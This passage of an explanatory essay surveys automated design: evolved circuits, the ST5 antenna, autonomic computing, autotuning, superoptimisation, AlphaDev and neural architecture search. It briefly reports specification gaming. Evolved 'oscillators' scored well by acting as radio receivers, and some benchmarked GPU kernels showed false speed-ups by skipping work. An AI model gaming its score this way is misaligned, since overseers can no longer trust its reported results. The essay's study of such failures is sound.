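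*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output and *k* is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the average frequency *f* equals the target. Below 60 cycles the score was just *a*, so that hum from the British mains supply, at 50 cycles, couldn't pass for oscillation.

Some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, although they were not oscillators. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and a switch left open provided the very high electrical resistance that a receiver needs. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Layzell describing his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

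Salon's article suggests that the radio supplied the frequency he wanted. According to Bird and Layzell, the signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly, but they were stable enough for the two milliseconds when the equipment sampled them.

The radio shows the limit of specification. Layzell could say exactly what he wanted, and had even thought to exclude mains hum, but his score still rewarded something else. Bird and Layzell draw a more favourable lesson, that the search had produced a new kind of sensor. A simulation could hardly have done this, because its programmer would have had to include the radio waves in advance.

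### Other chips, other temperatures

A circuit that depends on unplanned effects stops working properly when those effects change. Bird and Layzell report that swapping an oscillator's transistors for nominally identical ones shifted its frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others needed the oscilloscope to stay plugged in, because current was flowing through it to ground.

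Thompson's tone circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the search. When the chip was warmed to 43 °C, the output began to flicker on the fast tone, and at 23.5 °C it flickered on the slow one. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, although another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. A further hundred generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

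Work of this kind nearly stopped when the manufacturer withdrew Thompson's chip and the industry began encrypting the format of the settings. It became practical again after engineers decoded the format for a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one of these chips and loaded it onto three others. Two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the chip on which the oscillator had evolved to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The same chip produced nothing in a refrigerator until it warmed up again.

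Evolutionary search doesn't cause all of this variation. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand, without a clock, and its frequency differed by about 6 per cent across four chips. Conventional digital design hides such differences by making every part wait for a clock signal, which leaves some of the silicon's capability unused but lets manufacturers mass-produce chips that behave alike.

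### Making evolved circuits portable

Thompson had scored his circuits on one chip in one room, so nothing in the search favoured circuits that would work elsewhere. To fix this, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He had made a similar argument in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, which makes fault tolerance part of the task.

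Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus that followed, which Thompson called the "Evolvatron". It exposed candidate circuits to a set of controlled conditions. Thompson and Layzell were still pursuing the idea in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Around that time, Thompson's group thought that practically useful circuits of this unconventional kind were "in sight", but did not claim to have one yet.

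The answer is sound but limited. Hillis's parasites had already shown that a search can do much better with harder tests. But someone has to think of the conditions to include, and Thompson admitted that no set of tests could cover every combination. A circuit that has to work on ten chips also can't use an effect found on only one, so the more portable it must be, the fewer of the silicon's peculiarities the search can use. Those peculiarities were part of the reason the original circuit was so small.

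Another approach is to evolve a separate solution for every device. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe a system that tuned filters for mobile phones after manufacture, so makers could use cheaper components and discard fewer filters. They also describe a controller for an artificial hand that adapted to the electrical signals in its user's arm. Tech Briefs, an engineering publication, reports a proposal to evolve a spacecraft's circuits again whenever extreme heat or cold degrades them.

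These cases look like the better use of physical evolution, because portability hardly matters when each solution has to work in only one place. Each device does need a way to score its own circuits, which is simple for a filter with a known target frequency but much harder for a spacecraft facing conditions that nobody has described.

### The ST5 antenna

Researchers can also make designs portable by scoring them in simulation. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, launched three small satellites in 2006 with antennas that a team at the agency's Ames Research Center had evolved. The antennas looked like bent paper clips. Each candidate design was a set of instructions for bending and joining wire. Software calculated the design's radio pattern and scored how well it met the mission's requirements.

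According to the NASA team, a pair of conventional antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency in tests, compared with 93 per cent for a pair of evolved ones. The first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, against five for the conventional one. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team changed how it scored designs and had a new prototype in about a month.

Evolving the antenna mainly saved labour. The requirements were already exact, so specifying the goal was hardly a problem. The antenna had an unfamiliar shape but relied on known physics, because the simulator contained only known equations of electromagnetism. A second antenna bent to the same shape would work too. The simulator also didn't include nearby computers, so evolution couldn't produce a design that relied on picking up their signals.

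### Evolution in other materials

A silicon chip may be a poor place to look for useful unplanned effects, because its manufacturer has worked hard to suppress them. Bird and Layzell trace the use of other materials back to the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who in 1958 demonstrated devices made of electrodes in a solution of iron salts. Threads of iron grew where current flowed and dissolved where it didn't. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day he trained one device to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100, though he had not designed any part of it to respond to sound.

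Later experiments mostly keep the material fixed and evolve the voltages applied to it. New Electronics' *programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes a proposal to use liquid crystals and a 2014 attempt at the University of Durham with carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes are hard to arrange into neat wires, but this matters much less if the evolutionary search can use a tangle of them. At the University of Twente, researchers evolved settings for a network of gold nanoparticles in less than an hour, according to the electronics site I-Connect007.

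In 2025 a team led from Twente reported in *Nature* that it had built a speech recogniser partly from such material. Devices with a disordered structure extracted features from the raw sound, and a second analogue chip, running a trained neural network, identified the words. The recogniser's accuracy was close to that of ordinary software on two standard collections of spoken words. This is a laboratory result, and it depends at least as much on training as on evolution.

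Thompson's kind of evolved hardware has not become a routine way to make electronics. Whitley and colleagues say simulation dominates in research and industry because manufacturers need designs they can reproduce on any device. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose mutations, changed one of Google's chip circuits. That change also stayed within ordinary digital design, where engineers could check that the new circuit still computed the same results.

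## Computers that tune their own code

Google's engineers could check the circuit that AlphaEvolve had changed against a working original whose results it had to match. Layzell had no such original when his oscillator turned out to be a radio. Most of what engineers call self-optimisation relies on one. The machine looks for a faster way to do what the original does. This saves labour and sometimes beats experts, but people still have to decide what the program should do.

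### IBM's self-managing systems

In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning of a software complexity crisis. Some systems contained tens of millions of lines of code, and even skilled staff struggled to install, adjust and repair them. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described the company's remedy, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. An autonomic system would fit new components in by itself (which IBM called self-configuration), tune its own settings (self-optimisation), repair its own faults (self-healing) and defend itself against attacks (self-protection).

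Each managed part, such as a database, has a program called an autonomic manager, which runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose a ticket shop's database slows down on the morning a concert goes on sale. The manager measures the slow replies, traces them to a shortage of memory, works out how much memory it can take from the overnight reports, and changes the setting. The next round of measurements shows whether the change helped. Databases of the time could have hundreds of settings, and few people knew how to tune them.

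The article describes a plan and reports no measurements. Parts of the plan are now routine. Cloud services, for example, add servers automatically when traffic rises. But even the plan left some work to people. In its main example, an accounting system installs an upgrade, detects faulty output, goes back to the old version and identifies the faulty module. It then sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the bug.

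People also have to supply the goals. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human error but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake in stating a goal. An autonomic manager told only to minimise electricity costs might switch off the payroll server the night before payday. The loop can help people cope with complex systems, but it makes specifying goals correctly more important.

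### Timing every version

In *autotuning*, the computer goes beyond changing settings and also generates different versions of the code and times them. Its classic use is matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the running time of scientific programs. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 500 × 500 matrices in the ordinary way takes 500³, or 125 million, multiplications, but the two tables hold only half a million numbers, so the program uses each number 500 times. If it fetches the number from main memory every time, it will spend most of its time waiting. A fast program works on blocks that fit in the processor's cache, which is smaller than main memory but much quicker.

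The best block size depends on the cache, the processor and the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), and these interact in ways that are hard to predict. Experts used to spend months tuning the code for each machine, which was often nearly obsolete by the time they finished. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, replaced most of this work with a search that runs during installation:

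1. ATLAS estimates the size of the cache by timing reads from smaller and smaller stretches of memory.
2. It runs short tests to find out how the processor multiplies and adds, and roughly how many registers it has. Registers are the slots that hold the numbers in immediate use.
3. A code generator writes many versions of the multiplication routine, with different block sizes and orders of instructions.
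4. ATLAS times the versions on the machine, keeps the fastest, and tries further variations on it.

The first two steps shrink the search space. A version that works on *a* rows and *b* columns at once needs *ab* + *a* + *b* registers. With 16 registers, the best choice is 3 × 3, which performs nine multiplications for every six numbers it loads. With 32 registers, 4 × 5 fits and performs twenty multiplications for every nine numbers it loads.

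Sun's UltraSparc processor had 32 registers, but the first version of the gcc compiler for it could use only 16, so ATLAS chose code that used about 16. When a later version of gcc could use all 32, ATLAS found faster code that did too. Programmers tuning the library by hand would have had to do it twice.

Installing ATLAS took one to two hours for each level of numerical precision. Whaley and colleagues tested 500 × 500 matrix multiplication on 13 kinds of machine and found that ATLAS competed well with the manufacturers' own hand-tuned libraries. Its multiplication did worst against Sun's, but several other ATLAS routines built on that multiplication still compared well with Sun's versions, because Sun had tuned some of its routines much more carefully than others.

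ATLAS saved a great deal of labour, but people still had to choose the routine, write the generator and the timing code, and decide how to search. Whaley and colleagues also admit that a flexible generator soon becomes so complicated that outsiders can hardly contribute to it.

FFTW, an earlier library, takes a similar approach to the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A large transform can be broken into smaller ones in many ways. According to the *Cycle Counters* page of its manual, FFTW times different options and picks the fastest, or uses estimates if it can't read the processor's clock.

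Counting arithmetic operations would be a poor substitute for timing. Johnson and Frigo (2008), in *Implementing FFTs in Practice*, note that the best known method needs only about 25 per cent fewer operations than the standard method of 1965. Yet FFTW ran 5 to 40 times as fast as a textbook program using that standard method. The textbook program was written for teaching, however, and FFTW is only competitive with its real rivals, the manufacturers' libraries.

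### Searching for the shortest program

ATLAS can produce only the kinds of code that its generator's programmers thought of. *Superoptimisation* avoids that restriction by searching sequences of machine instructions directly. Massalin (1987) introduced the name in *Superoptimizer* and described a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it found one that did the same job as the original code.

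One job was to return −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A compiler produced nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The search found a four-instruction version. It uses the carry bit, which the processor sets when a calculation overflows or has to borrow, and none of its instructions tests whether the number is positive or negative.

| Instruction | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
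|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract a second register and the carry from that register | register = −1 | register = 0 | register = 0 |
| Negate the doubled input | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Double the second register and add the carry | result = −1 | result = 0 | result = 1 |

Exhaustive search works only for very short programs. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences of length four. Massalin's program tested 50,000 candidates a second, so it could test them all in about 33 minutes. Sequences of length six would take about 230 days, and the 10²⁰ sequences of length ten would take some 63 million years.

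Massalin's search reached programs of twelve instructions in several hours by allowing only a small set of instructions and skipping sequences that couldn't be part of a shortest program, such as making the same copy twice. It could test 50,000 candidates a second because it ran each one on a few inputs instead of proving it correct. For the sign function, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminated most wrong candidates immediately. Candidates that passed were then tested on every number from −1,024 to 1,024. These are only about 2,000 of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, so Massalin also checked the results by hand, and reported never finding a wrong one.

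Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying every sequence. Their program, STOKE, allows up to 50 instructions from a set of several hundred. Even without counting the choice of registers, 400 instructions and a length of 50 would give about 10¹³⁰ sequences. STOKE makes random changes to one candidate, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the score, which STOKE tries to minimise, as

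cost = *w*₁ × (error) + *w*₂ × (running time)

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much correctness and speed count. The error is the number of wrong binary digits in the output, with penalties for crashes. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. It also keeps a change that raises the cost by *d* with probability e^(−0.1*d*), which is 37 per cent for a rise of 10 and under 1 per cent for a rise of 50. This lets it climb out of a local optimum.

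STOKE could run a candidate on nearly 500,000 test inputs a second, but could attempt well under 100 proofs in that time. It therefore tries to prove a candidate equivalent to the original only after the candidate has passed all the tests, normally 32. If the proof fails, the prover supplies an input on which the two programs differ, and STOKE adds it to the tests. The tests get harder as the search goes on, rather like Hillis's parasites, but STOKE also requires a proof that covers every input.

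STOKE's best result was for a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Its version has 11 instructions and runs 1.6 times as fast as the output of gcc at a high optimisation setting, and slightly faster than code an expert wrote by hand. gcc used four multiplications where the processor could do the job in one. Compilers improve code in small steps that each preserve its meaning, and no series of such steps leads from the old version to the new one. STOKE found the new version by starting from random instructions and searching first for correct code, then for fast code.

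The search's success depended on how the scoring rule gave partial credit. An early rule gave no credit for the right value in the wrong register, and the search did little better than random guessing. A rule that penalized this mistake only slightly solved the problem. No such fix was available for rounding a number up to the next power of two, which is another case of deceptive fitness. The correct answer has a single 1 among its binary digits, so a useless program that always returns zero gets all but one digit right on every test.

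STOKE also couldn't handle loops as a whole. On a program that walked through a list, its code was slower than gcc's because it still copied a pointer to and from memory on every pass through the loop. gcc's code loaded the pointer into a register before the loop began, which STOKE couldn't do because it worked only on the code inside the loop. Unlike Massalin's search, STOKE doesn't guarantee that its result is the best possible.

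Superoptimised code can be as hard to understand as Thompson's tone circuit, but this is much less of a problem. If the new code is proved equivalent to the original, engineers can trust it without understanding it. To change its behaviour, they can edit the readable original and run the search again.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later replaced random changes with moves chosen by a neural network. Its AlphaTensor system, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues published in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Volker Strassen had shown in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice reduces the count for two 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 49.

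AlphaTensor treats the search as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products belong in which cell of the answer. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the grid. When only zeros remain, the moves form a method that is guaranteed to be correct. The player loses a point for each move, so the best game has the fewest multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic, with coefficients limited to whole numbers from −2 to 2, the game for 4 × 4 matrices has 5⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10³³, possible moves at each turn.

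| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaTensor | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 48 | 47 | ordinary |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 80 | 76 | ordinary |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 47 | binary only (1 + 1 = 0) |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 98 | 96 | binary only (1 + 1 = 0) |

The last record stood for only a few days before Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, starting from AlphaTensor's solution, used a conventional search to reduce the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. By 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole had a method for 5 × 5 matrices that needs 93 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, and AlphaEvolve had found one for 4 × 4 complex matrices that needs 48.

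Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, as FFTW had shown. DeepMind therefore also scored methods by their running time on particular chips, and reported speeding up large matrix multiplications by 10 to 20 per cent. Standard libraries still mostly use the ordinary method, because Strassen's method and similar ones need extra memory and lose some accuracy.

AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in 2023, had more practical effect. It builds a program one machine instruction at a time and is scored on correct output and speed. Its program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, where the existing code had 18, and its program for five numbers has 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it matched the existing 28. It saved an instruction in the three-number sort because, if an earlier step has already put B and C in order, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B.

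Such a routine is easy to check. If it only compares and moves numbers, its behaviour depends only on their order. Five numbers have 541 possible orders, counting ties, so testing the routine on all of them amounts to proving it correct.

LLVM, a widely used compiler project, adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines in its C++ library. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70 per cent for short lists but about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000 items, where sorting a few numbers at a time is a small part of the work. The result was also less remarkable than the headlines suggested. Within days, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed that GPT-4, an ordinary language model, could find the same saving in the routine for sorting three numbers with a little prompting. The following month, Cassio Neri published a routine that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

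### GPU kernels in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work has moved to *kernels*, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. A language model writes the kernel, and surrounding software compiles, tests and times it. The original version of the operation, usually written with the PyTorch library, sets the correct output.

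*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) describes a system that explores several lines of revision, with 50 rounds for each kernel. The system produced 14 kernels that beat PyTorch's eager mode, which runs each operation as it comes without first optimising the whole program. Examples ranged from 1.52 to 2.83 times as fast. These gains are on single operations. If an operation takes 5 per cent of a model's running time, making it 2.83 times as fast speeds up the model by only about 3 per cent.

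Averages over many kernels can mislead too. If nine kernels run no faster and a tenth runs 40 times as fast, the ordinary average speed-up is 4.9, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten figures and takes the tenth root, is 1.45. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that published results often mix up correctness, broad gains and a few very large ones. In its comparison on KernelBench, a common benchmark for this work, 99 per cent of the kernels from a system called QiMeng-Kernel were correct on one type of GPU, but only 66 per cent were faster than the baseline and 8 per cent were twice as fast.

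Stricter measurement can turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models one attempt at each task. Under the usual rules, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. The average fell to 0.88 when they let PyTorch use the GPU's faster arithmetic and guarded against false speed-ups from kernels that skipped part of the work. This doesn't contradict Brodsky's result, because ATLAS depended on timing its code and trying again, which a model with one attempt can't do.

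Zhang and colleagues also measured memory, which speed tests usually leave out, and found that 28 per cent of the best model's kernels raised peak memory use. PyTorch's output defines what a kernel has to compute, but people still have to decide how much extra memory a faster kernel may use.

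## How neural architecture search works and what it has found

*Neural architecture search* (NAS) automates the design of a network's architecture, whereas a faster kernel only speeds up an operation the designer has already chosen. The architecture is the structure fixed before training sets the weights: how many layers there are, what each one computes and which layers feed into which. Until about 2016, people designed nearly all important architectures by hand, mostly by changing something, training the network for hours or days and seeing whether it did better.

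Researchers had been evolving small networks since the late 1980s, but training thousands of large ones required computing power like Google's. Network design is a fairly easy test for automated search because the goal is easy to state. To find a network that labels photographs, for example, researchers can score candidates on photographs that people have already labelled.

### The parts of a search

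In a 2019 survey, Thomas Elsken, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Frank Hutter described NAS methods as having three parts: a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. The strategy decides which candidate to try next. The performance estimate is a fitness function, and it usually takes the most computation.

Li, Lin and Wang (2025), in *CoLLM-NAS*, use a search space small enough to count, called NAS-Bench-201. It consists of designs for a "cell", a small piece of network that repeats many times inside a fixed frame. The cell has four points with six connections between them, and each connection gets one of five options:

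- nothing, which removes the connection
- a *skip connection*, which passes the data on unchanged
- a 1 × 1 convolution
- a 3 × 3 convolution, which applies the same few weights to every 3 × 3 patch of the image
- average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood

That gives 15,625 (5⁶) networks. Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang trained all of them for the benchmark, so other researchers can test a search strategy by looking up their scores.

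Practical spaces are far too large for this. The supplement to *CoLLM-NAS* (2026) describes one for mobile phones in which each block has three possible kernel sizes and three possible widths, giving nine versions. A stage has two, three or four blocks, so it has 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 versions. Five stages give about 2 × 10¹⁹ networks, not counting the choice of input image size.

The search has to solve one problem inside another. Write α for the architecture and *w* for the weights:

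- outer problem: choose α to minimise *L*val(*w**(α), α)
- inner problem: *w**(α) is the *w* that minimises *L*train(*w*, α)

*L*train is the error on the training data and *L*val is the error on separate validation data. A large enough network can memorise its training data, so choosing α by training error would favour networks that memorise. The search is slow because each score in the outer problem requires solving the inner one, which means training a network. Trying 1,000 networks at ten hours each takes over 400 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day).

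Most progress in NAS has therefore come from estimating a candidate's performance with less computation. A search can train each candidate briefly, train a smaller version of it, or score it without any training. These shortcuts can mislead. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, note that on standard benchmarks even the strongest training-free scores have rank correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the real results.

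### The early methods, 2016 to 2019

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern field in 2016 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A "controller" network wrote out an architecture as a list of choices, such as the height and width of each filter. The system trained the resulting network and used its validation accuracy to compute a reward *R*. It then adjusted the controller's weights in proportion to

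(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*(α)

where *P*(α) is the probability that the controller would write that architecture, ∇ log *P*(α) is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. If the average is 0.90, a reward of 0.92 makes the same choices more likely next time and 0.85 makes them less likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs. Its best network mislabelled 3.65 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best hand-designed network of the time mislabelled 3.46 per cent. Turing's remark about rewards applies here, since all that computing gave the controller only 12,800 numbers to learn from, one for each network.

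Google's next search, NASNet, looked for a good cell instead of a whole network and stacked copies of the best one. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues searched the same space of cells to compare reinforcement learning with evolution. Their evolutionary method kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the best of these with one mutation, trained the copy, and discarded the oldest network in the population, however good its score. Because training involves chance, a mediocre network sometimes scores well by luck, but under this rule its design lasts only if its descendants also score well after fresh training. Evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning, though their final results were close.

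*Weight sharing* reduced the computation most. Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced it to this line of work in 2018 with ENAS, which trains one large network, or *supernet*, containing every candidate. In the 15,625-network space, only the two convolutions have weights to train. Six connections with two convolutions each make 12 sets of weights per cell, and every candidate uses weights from these 12 sets. A candidate then needs only a quick test, with no training of its own. The test is less accurate than training each candidate separately, because the shared weights are a compromise among thousands of networks and may suit some much better than others.

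DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2018, did away with separate candidates during the search. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of all its options:

output = Σ *p*ᵢ × *o*ᵢ(*x*), with *p*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*a*ⱼ)

Here *o*ᵢ(*x*) is what option *i* does to the input *x*, and *a*ᵢ is an adjustable number that sets how much the search favours that option. This way of turning numbers into shares that add up to 1 is called a softmax. With five options and every *a* at zero, each gets a fifth. If one *a* rises to 1, its share becomes 40 per cent and the others fall to 15 per cent. Because the shares vary smoothly, the search can adjust them by the same method that trains the weights. It alternates between a step for the weights on training data and a step for the shares on validation data, without ever finishing the inner problem of training the weights.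 At the end it keeps the strongest options and discards the rest.

The DARTS paper compared small networks from several searches on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le's original result is not directly comparable because only the later networks were trained with a random square of each image blanked out.

| Method | Strategy | Search cost in GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 3.65% |
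| NASNet | reinforcement learning on cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Real and colleagues | evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | reinforcement learning with shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | softmax mixture | 4 | 2.76% |

DARTS often fails. In a comparison by Li and colleagues on NAS-Bench-201, it finds a network with 54.30 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while three later methods, two of them repairs of DARTS, reach 93 to 94 per cent. Dong and Yang traced the bad result to a cell made entirely of skip connections, which computes almost nothing. One likely reason the search favours skip connections is that they work from the start, whereas a convolution is useless until its weights have been trained. Skip connections also help the supernet to train, so their share grows for reasons unrelated to the final network. The final step does further damage because it keeps only the winning option.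 If that option has a 40 per cent share, the search discards 60 per cent of the mixture it has just been scoring.

These methods are now mostly history. Researchers still use their parts, especially the supernet and Real's form of evolution.

### Random networks from the same space

An error of 2.76 per cent is little evidence of how well a search works unless one knows how a randomly chosen network would do. The DARTS paper tested this and found that a random search with the same budget reached an error of 3.29 per cent.

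Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested a stronger random baseline in 2019. They trained a supernet on randomly chosen architectures, used it to score a random sample, and fully trained the best. This method averaged about 2.85 per cent error on CIFAR-10, close to DARTS, and slightly beat DARTS on a language task. They also complained that many NAS papers did not publish enough code and detail to repeat their results exactly.

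In 2020, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared the networks found by eight NAS methods on five datasets with the average of random networks from the same space, trained in the same way. Many of the methods barely beat the average. They also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, whose accuracies on CIFAR-10 all fell between about 96 and 97.6 per cent. Adding all the usual tricks to a plain training procedure raised accuracy by about three percentage points, roughly twice the gap between the worst and best architecture. Researchers who introduce a new search method together with a better training procedure could therefore easily attribute gains from the training to the search.

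Random search does so well here because even a small sample is likely to include a good enough candidate. The chance that at least one of *n* random candidates falls in the best 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95 per cent for 60 candidates. A candidate in the best 5 per cent is good enough in the DARTS space because nearly everything there is good. Its designers allowed only operations that already worked and fixed the frame around the cell. If only one candidate in a million were any good, 60 random tries would almost certainly miss it.

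This is a serious objection to the early claims for NAS, though it applies to narrow search spaces. In 2020, Gabriel Bender and colleagues compared shared-weight search with random search on a series of larger spaces for classifying images and detecting objects. The results depended on the problem, but shared-weight search did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks.

### Designing for a particular phone

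Search has a stronger case when the goal includes something that people judge badly, such as running time on a particular chip. MnasNet, which a Google team published in 2018, timed candidates on an actual Pixel phone and scored each one as

accuracy × (running time / target time)^(−0.07)

Doubling the running time multiplies the score by 2^(−0.07), or about 0.95, so a network twice as slow has to be about 5 per cent more accurate to score the same. The team chose the exponent because doubling the time typically raised accuracy by about that much. As with ATLAS, the measurement reflects every quirk of the processor, so nobody has to model it.

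EfficientNet, by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le (2019), used a similar search to find one small network, but counted each candidate's arithmetic operations instead of timing it. This network was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, and used about a tenth of the computation. Tan and Le then enlarged it in steps, each of which multiplied the number of layers by 1.2, their width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15, roughly doubling the computation. The largest version correctly labelled 84.3 per cent of test images on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with 8.4 times fewer parameters than the best earlier network.

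EfficientNet is probably the best-known success of NAS, but the search deserves only part of the credit, because people designed the blocks and the scaling method. In 2021 Irwan Bello and colleagues retrained the old ResNet design with modern techniques and a better scaling rule. Their networks matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's AI chips. Tan and Le had set their search to favor networks with few operations, but fewer operations don't always mean faster computation, as FFTW had shown with Fourier transforms.

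Hardware-aware search saves the most labour when there are many devices, because engineers could hardly design a separate network for every phone on the market. Once-for-All, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains a single supernet and then extracts a suitable network for each phone or chip without further training.

### People designed the transformer

People designed the most important architecture of the period, the transformer. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues published it in 2017, while Google's searches were running, and nearly all large language models still use some version of it. Its main operation is *attention*, in which each word of a text draws information from the others according to how relevant they are. None of the search spaces in the table above contained attention, so those searches could not have found the transformer, however much computing they used.

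In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le used the transformer as the starting candidate in an evolutionary search. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the large version of the original transformer at English–German translation with 37.6 per cent fewer parameters. The search became notorious after an outside estimate put its carbon emissions at those of five cars over their lifetimes. Google researchers later calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high, partly because it missed that the search had trained small models as stand-ins for large ones.

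Primer (So and colleagues, 2021) searched at a lower level, over the basic operations that make up a language model's program. Most of its gains came from two simple changes, squaring the output of a common function inside the network and adding a small convolution to the attention step. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the original's training computation to reach the same quality. NVIDIA later used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 models.

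These are useful improvements, but Primer is still a transformer. Such gains also may not carry over to other implementations. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, and found that most made no meaningful difference in a new codebase.

### Searching inside pretrained models

Training one large language model can cost millions of dollars, so a search can't train thousands. NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) gets round this by starting from a finished model. It works in four steps:

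1. For each layer, it trains cheaper replacements to imitate the original layer's output. Some have simpler attention, some are narrower, and some leave a part out.
2. It puts each replacement into the original model by itself and measures the damage.
3. It picks the combination with the least total damage that fits the required speed and memory.
4. It trains the assembled model further, so that the new parts work together.

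Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and with 54 options for each layer there are 54⁸⁰ possible models, about 10¹³⁸. Puzzle needs at most 54 × 80 = 4,320 measurements, because it assumes that the damage from separate replacements adds up. The resulting model had 51 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, ran 2.17 times as fast on one GPU, and kept 98.4 per cent of the original's average benchmark score.

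The additive assumption fails when a search replaces nearly all of a model's blocks. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) tests this on image models with twelve blocks, using a method that also allows for interactions between pairs of blocks. When one model had to run in 40 to 45 per cent of its original time, random sampling with the same amount of computation found versions that were 9 to 17 percentage points more accurate than the pairwise method's before further training. Further training could change the ranking, however. At 45 and 50 per cent of the original time, the pairwise method began far behind an evolutionary search that used the same amount of computation, but was ahead after further training. Choosing a model by a quick score taken before that training can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

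Jet-Nemotron, also from NVIDIA (2025), keeps most of a pretrained model's weights frozen and searches mainly over its attention layers. Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every word with all the earlier ones, which means about 500,000 pairs for a text of 1,000 words and about 50 million for one of 10,000. *Linear attention* keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the summary loses detail. The search found where full attention was worth keeping, and the 2-billion-parameter model has it in only two of its 28 layers. NVIDIA reports accuracy similar to that of comparable models and text generation up to 53.6 times as fast, with the largest speed-up on very long texts. People designed the new linear-attention block and used the search to decide where to put it and to tune its dimensions.

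### Language models as designers

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to propose architectures, expecting a model trained on thousands of papers to waste fewer trials than random mutation.

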